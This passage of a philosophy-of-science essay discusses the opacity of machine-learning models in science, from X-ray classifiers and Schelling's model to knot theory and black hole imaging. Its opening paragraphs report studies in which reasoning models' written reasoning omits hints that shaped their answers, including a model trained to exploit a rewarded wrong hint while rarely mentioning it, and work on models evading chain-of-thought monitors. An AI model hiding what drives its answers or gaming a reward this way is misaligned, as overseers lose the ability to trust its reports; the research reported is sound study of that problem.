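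Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer without examining the model's internal workings. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain option. If a model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was there, the hint had very probably influenced it. They then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

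In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer suggested by a hint. The model learned to choose that answer on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the settings its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

These rates come from two models released in early 2025 and from one type of influence, so they may not hold for later models or other tasks. A model can also easily use a hint without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, by Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025), examines harder tasks, in which a model has to write out intermediate steps to succeed. Written reasoning is probably more informative on these tasks, because the model needs the text to reach its answer. But other things may also influence the answer, so a reader still cannot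 assume that the account is complete.

Chen and colleagues learned that a hint mattered by removing it and running the model again, which resembles the direct approach that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. This works only for influences that someone has thought to test, whereas a good explanation would also reveal unsuspected ones.

### What a perfectly faithful explanation would leave open

Scientists often use post-hoc explanations to learn about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, call a model reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation faithful if it matches the model. They argue that reliability and faithfulness together do not justify a claim about the causes or mechanisms behind a phenomenon, however high the standards for each.

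In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that tell left from right on the image. This explanation was faithful, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers were useful only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps highlighted the markers in the same way as the cloudy areas in the lungs, so people needed to know about medicine and the sources of the images to tell which were related to the disease.

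Testing on data from more hospitals exposed this mistake, but it would not expose every mistake of this kind. Oh and Jin suppose that, in every population researchers can test, sick patients lie in a different position from healthy ones during an X-ray. A network that relied on posture would then pass every test. To catch the mistake, someone would have to suspect posture and find a sick patient who lay in the same position as healthy patients.

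A model can predict every possible case correctly and still work differently from the phenomenon, as the exclusive-or network does from the staircase lamp. Researchers can reduce this difference by building causal assumptions into a model before training. Oh and Jin reply that a faithful explanation will then describe a structure that the researchers put there themselves.

Their argument applies to transparent models as much as to opaque ones, so it is not a special objection to post-hoc methods. Even if the argument is right, these methods can still suggest hypotheses. If a faithful explanation shows that a network relies on an unfamiliar shadow in the lung, doctors have a hypothesis to compare with what they know about the disease and to test on patients.

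## Whether an opaque model can help to explain the phenomenon it predicts

Oh and Jin argued that even a faithful explanation of a network may reveal little about the disease it detects. Other philosophers ask whether scientists can understand a phenomenon by using a network that nobody has explained. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, answers that they can if they have enough evidence connecting the network to the phenomenon.

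### Details that make no difference

One of Sullivan's examples is a program that computes factorials. The factorial of 7 is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A program can keep a running product and multiply it by one number after another, or it can treat the factorial of 7 as 7 times the factorial of 6, and so on down to 1. The computer takes different steps in the two cases, but a climate scientist whose model needs a factorial can ignore the difference. Sullivan calls this kind of ignorance an implementation black box. She thinks it matters only if someone asks about the implementation itself, or if the hidden details would change the result.

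Readers can also learn from Schelling's model of segregation, without knowing which piece moved where or in what order, how mild preferences could divide a city. In the version Sullivan describes, a piece moves to the nearest empty square when more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other colour. A piece with eight neighbours stays if three of them match it and moves if only two do.

Sullivan calls this a how-possibly explanation, because it identifies a mechanism that could produce segregation. A how-actually explanation would identify what did produce it in real cities, which the model cannot do alone. When Schelling published the model, nobody had shown that such preferences influence where people move. Studies by W. A. V. Clark in 1991 and 1992 supplied limited evidence. If researchers had found instead that institutional racism causes all segregation, the model would have been just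 as easy to follow but would not have explained segregation in any actual city. Sullivan uses the term *link uncertainty* for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is meant to represent.

The example shows convincingly that a transparent model may explain nothing. It is less useful for showing that opacity is harmless, because everyone knows the important parts of Schelling's model, which are the rule for moving and what the pieces stand for. Sullivan grants that people who knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out could hardly explain segregation, so her argument requires deep networks to be less opaque than that. She thinks they are, since scientists know how they trained a network and can use saliency maps to see roughly what it responds to. The second reason looks weaker now than when she wrote, because Bilodeau and colleagues have since got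 poor results with attribution methods on images.

### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained the first, Deep Patient, on the medical records of over 700,000 people. They tested how well it predicted 78 diseases in 76,214 patients and reported a 15% gain in accuracy. But it predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, though this should have been easy. The researchers suspected that because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, the frequency of those tests is a poor guide to who is ill. This suggests that for other diseases the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order a test. Sullivan concludes that Deep Patient shows how it is possible to predict many diseases from records and points to correlations worth investigating, but does not yet explain why anyone falls ill.

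Another network classifies photographs of moles, and its makers say it recognises melanoma better than dermatologists. The link is much stronger here because doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, and they use appearance to decide when to take a biopsy. Sullivan thinks the network can help doctors understand why a certain mole calls for treatment, at least in people with white skin, whose moles appear in most of the training photographs.

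The link is weakest for a network that Wang and Kosinski trained in 2018 to tell gay people from straight people in photographs from dating sites. With five photographs of each person, its area under the ROC curve was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for the theory that sexual orientation results from hormones before birth. But many of the features the network used reflected grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones.

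Since the three networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding, Sullivan infers that link uncertainty makes the difference. The comparison shows that the link matters, but it can't rule out that opacity matters too. Three plants in the same dim room may grow at different rates because they get different amounts of water, and all three might still grow better by the window. To find out whether opacity matters, one would have to compare models with equally good links but different degrees of opacity.

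The link is also harder to establish for Deep Patient than for Schelling's model. Clark knew what to investigate because Schelling's rule is about preferences. Nobody can look for independent evidence of a pattern in Deep Patient without first finding out what the pattern is, so opacity helps keep link uncertainty high. Even with that evidence, Deep Patient would show that certain records are associated with a certain disease but not how one leads to the other, whereas Schelling's model shows how preferences lead to segregation.

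### What an explanation has to contain

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied to Sullivan in 2022 that scientists' poor understanding of deep networks does limit what they can understand with them. They say her claim is true but not very significant if "understanding" means something weak, and false if it means being able to explain why something happens. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart repeats their complaint that she leaves out how-actually explanations. This is a little unfair, since she discusses them at some length and says that Deep Patient does not provide one. But none of her networks clearly provides one. The mole classifier comes closest, but it helps to explain a doctor's decision to remove a mole, not the cancer.

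In this later paper, from 2025, Beisbart works out what a network would have to provide. He imagines a scientist who trains a network, runs it once and learns that there will be a thunderstorm, and he asks whether she understands why. The case is realistic. In 2021 Weyn and colleagues trained networks to forecast four weather variables for the whole globe, using almost no knowledge of meteorology, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading weather centre.

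Beisbart draws his conditions from several existing accounts of understanding so that his conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. The scientist needs an explanation, which Beisbart takes to be an argument that concludes that the event occurs, contains nothing irrelevant, and includes something explanatory such as a law, a cause or a mechanism. It must be correct, at least in central respects. She must accept it, with good reason, and be able to reason with it, for example by inferring what would have happened if the air had been drier.

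A network's forecast can be written as an argument:

1. The measurements given to the network are true of the atmosphere.
2. The atmosphere behaves in accordance with f, the function that the network computes.
3. Therefore the forecast is true.

The second line is the problem because the function f is not a known law and describes no cause or mechanism. Perhaps one could break f down into assumptions that do, but nobody can tell without knowing much more about the network.

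A conventional weather simulation is no easier to follow than the network, but scientists know that it contains the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, because they built those equations into it. As he does elsewhere, Beisbart therefore blames the lack of a higher-level description of the network rather than opacity in Humphreys's sense.

Without an explanation, the scientist can meet the remaining conditions only in a weaker form. She can believe that the network contains a correct explanation without knowing what it is, and with practice she may learn to anticipate its forecasts. Beisbart would say that she has some understanding of the weather, in the sense that she grasps how its aspects are connected, but that she doesn't understand why this storm occurred.

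Researchers have sometimes found explanations inside trained networks. Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the observed orbits of the planets, searched for a short formula that matched what it had learned, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. However, they had designed the network so that certain connections represented forces between pairs of bodies, and they had assumed Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated orbits did not have these assumptions built in, and the forces it predicted did not fit any single law, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

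Beisbart also denies that Sullivan's link is enough, because scientists may have strong evidence that a network tracks the correlations in its target and still have no explanation. Sullivan could answer that she requires more, since she also speaks of connecting the causes or dependencies that a model uncovers to those at work in the world. Her definition allows either reading, and both cause difficulties. If evidence of accurate tracking is enough, the exclusive-or network has an excellent link to the staircase lamp, which it doesn't explain. If the evidence has to concern the dependencies inside the model, someone must first discover those dependencies, and opacity makes that difficult.

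### Learning from many runs

Beisbart's negative verdict applies to someone who runs a network once. Scientists can learn more by running a model repeatedly with different inputs. Knüsel and Baumberger describe a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on changes in the Earth's surface temperature and on the factors that alter the planet's energy balance. The model reproduced the observed warming only when the researchers included human influence. This supports the claim that people caused at least part of the warming, and the researchers didn't need to examine the trees to draw that conclusion. One could do the same with a network.

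Sullivan's position looks much better here, because the researchers needed background knowledge of the climate rather than a detailed account of the model. They had to assume that the change in input was not a proxy for a change in some other cause missing from the data. The result is also only part of an explanation. It identifies a cause but not how greenhouse gases warm the planet, which climate scientists already knew from physics.

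Beisbart therefore concludes that scientists can use deep networks to obtain information that goes into an explanation, which is what the optimists have mostly described, but that a network does not usually give them an explanation in the way a theory does.

### A clue about knots

Mathematicians can use an opaque network to find a result and then justify it without mentioning the network. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) relies on the old distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they give reasons for accepting them. He argues that philosophers worry about opacity because they assume scientists treat a network's output as a finding, whereas scientists often treat it as a hint.

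One of his two cases comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Each knot has geometric and algebraic invariants, properties that stay the same however one deforms the loop. Mathematicians had imagined that the two kinds were connected but had no evidence for it. In 2021 a team trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant called the signature from a list of geometric ones. The network was right about 78% of the time on knots outside its training data, compared with about 25% for guessing. Some connection therefore seemed very likely.

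The team then measured how strongly the network's loss responded to a small change in each geometric invariant. It responded most strongly to three of them, the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ, which is a complex number, and the longitudinal translation λ. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope, as the real part of λ/μ. For example, if λ is 6 and μ is 1 + i, then λ/μ is 3 − 3i and the natural slope is 3. Their initial conjecture related this slope to the signature.

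A mathematician can check a proof of such a conjecture without knowing that a network suggested it. The proof does not rely on the 78% figure, and an error in the network would at worst have misdirected the team's research. Duede is right that opacity does not weaken a result obtained in this way.

But he goes too far when he calls the networks in such work fully opaque. The team got its decisive clue by finding out which inputs mattered, and this made the network less what-opaque. If the team had known only that the signature was predictable, it would have had good reason to look for a connection but much less idea where to look. Opacity can therefore hinder discovery as well, by hiding the pattern that the network has found. In the extreme case, which Boge describes, scientists lack even the concepts to recognise the pattern.

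Knot theory is also an unusually easy case because mathematicians can prove their results. Scientists have to justify a network's output when it is itself the result, as Duede says it is in the recent breakthrough in predicting how proteins fold. He thinks a good record on test data is generally not enough for most disciplines. Durán's reliabilism also allows other kinds of evidence, and a recent study of astronomy tries to specify which kinds would be enough.

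### Photographing a black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope is a group of radio telescopes around the world that together have roughly the resolution of a single dish as wide as the Earth. Because there are only a few telescopes, the data have large gaps, and many different images would fit them. Imaging algorithms fill the gaps by assuming, for instance, that brightness varies smoothly. The team compares images from several methods to check that what they see doesn't come only from such assumptions. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the methods strongly favour a ring. The positions of the bright spots on the ring vary between methods, so the team does not trust them.

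All this takes time, and the team published its image from the 2018 observations only in 2024. Machine learning would be faster. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, ask whether astronomers could trust an opaque method with this work, and propose conditions for doing so. The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers should track any bias the method may introduce. For a familiar kind of observation, they should also have tested the method on cases where they know the answer by other means. For a new kind, such as imaging at higher resolution, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

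Their example is a search for asteroids in the archive of the Hubble Space Telescope. In its first phase, 11,482 volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, which researchers used to train a classifier. The classifier then flagged 2,487 possible new trails in the full archive. Scientists inspected them and confirmed 1,701, so almost a third did not pass. This fits well with Doboszewski and Elder's view that trust belongs to the whole procedure, including the inspection. Checking also takes labour, which reduces the time that machine learning saves.

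Opacity makes it harder to find out why a model fails. In one cosmology study, a model learned to estimate the density of matter in the universe from a single simulated galaxy, to within about 10%, but it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. The two sets presumably differ in some way that affects the model's estimates, but the difference was hard to identify because nobody knew what the model had learned.

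Doboszewski and Elder found the most troubling opacity in simulations rather than in machine learning. Astronomers simulate the hot gas around Sagittarius A* to work out the black hole's physical properties, and they compared the simulations with eleven facts from observation. None of the standard models matched all eleven. Six models with modified assumptions seemed to, until longer runs showed that each failed to match at least one. The physics may be incomplete, one of the measurements may be wrong, or the fault may be numerical. Lenhard and Winsberg described the same difficulty in tracing errors in climate models. Doboszewski and Elder say scientists should open this black box because they want to know what is wrong with their picture of Sagittarius A*.

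PRIMO, a method that learns from 30,720 snapshots of such simulations, has produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that is about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO does not use a deep network, and researchers do not generally regard its kind of learning as opaque. Even so, Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on the image's finest details, because they are finer than the telescopes can resolve and no independent method can confirm them. By their standards, an opaque network whose results agree with those of other methods deserves more trust than an interpretable method whose results nobody can check.

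They conclude that astronomers have little reason to insist on interpretable models when the conditions they set out are met. When those conditions aren't met, they recommend not relying on the result. Bias in an image of a black hole is unlikely to do anyone serious harm, but they accept stronger demands for interpretability in criminal justice, where opacity makes it hard to judge whether a decision was fair and the person affected may have a right to know its basis.

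Their argument mainly supports trust in results and only partly applies to explanation. Agreement between methods can justify believing that there is a ring around Sagittarius A*. But to explain the ring in terms of the black hole's mass and the surrounding gas, astronomers need the simulations, the part of the project they understand least.

### What opacity costs each aim

Ratti says that scientists have epistemic control over a method to the extent that it responds to the standards of their field (tracking) and some of them can say in the field's own terms how it arrives at its results (tracing). What counts as tracking depends on the scientists' aims. Biologists explain how a cancer develops by describing a mechanism's parts and how they affect one another. To use a neural network for this, they would have to match its components, and the relations between them, to biological parts and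 processes, which Ratti considers impossible with the large models that perform best. If they only want to sort tumours into molecular types, they can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements.

Ratti infers that opacity impairs control only for a "narrow set" of aims. The set may be small, but it includes mechanistic explanation, which he says molecular biologists see as the goal of their discipline. Control over classification is also only as good as the comparisons. Ratti mentions networks that detect cancer from irrelevant information in an image, much as the X-ray networks relied on markers.

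His argument is stronger when he points out how much people decide for themselves. They choose the data, the measure of success, and whether a tumour classifier should miss fewer tumours but raise more false alarms. These choices give them partial control over even an opaque network, but don't reveal what it has learned.

Much of the apparent disagreement about opacity arises because philosophers have different aims. Duede defends opaque models as a source of ideas, Doboszewski and Elder defend them as a source of justified results, and Beisbart doubts that they can provide explanations. These positions are largely compatible. Sullivan's position is harder to classify because her argument works well for explanations of how something could happen but much less well for explanations of why it does.

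| Aim | What opacity damages | What scientists can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Little, as long as new cases resemble old ones. Otherwise failures are hard to foresee and to diagnose | Test the model on data from other sources |
| Discovery | The clue, if the network has found a pattern that nobody can identify | Find out which inputs matter, then study them by other means |
| Justification | The chance to check how the model reached its result | Check the result itself with independent methods |
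| Explanation | The explanation, which scientists cannot state and may not know to be there | Describe the network in terms of the phenomenon, or build the explanation from other research |

Machine learning may also change a field's aims. Ratti argues that a tool brings its own norms into a field, because people who want to use it well have to ask the questions it is suited to. Biologists who adopt machine learning will tend to put classification and prediction ahead of mechanisms. The loss could then be hard to notice, because fewer people would be looking for the explanations that opaque models fail to supply. Ratti says this shift is already well under way in biology, but he supports the claim with an argument about cancer genomics, not with figures on what biologists now study.
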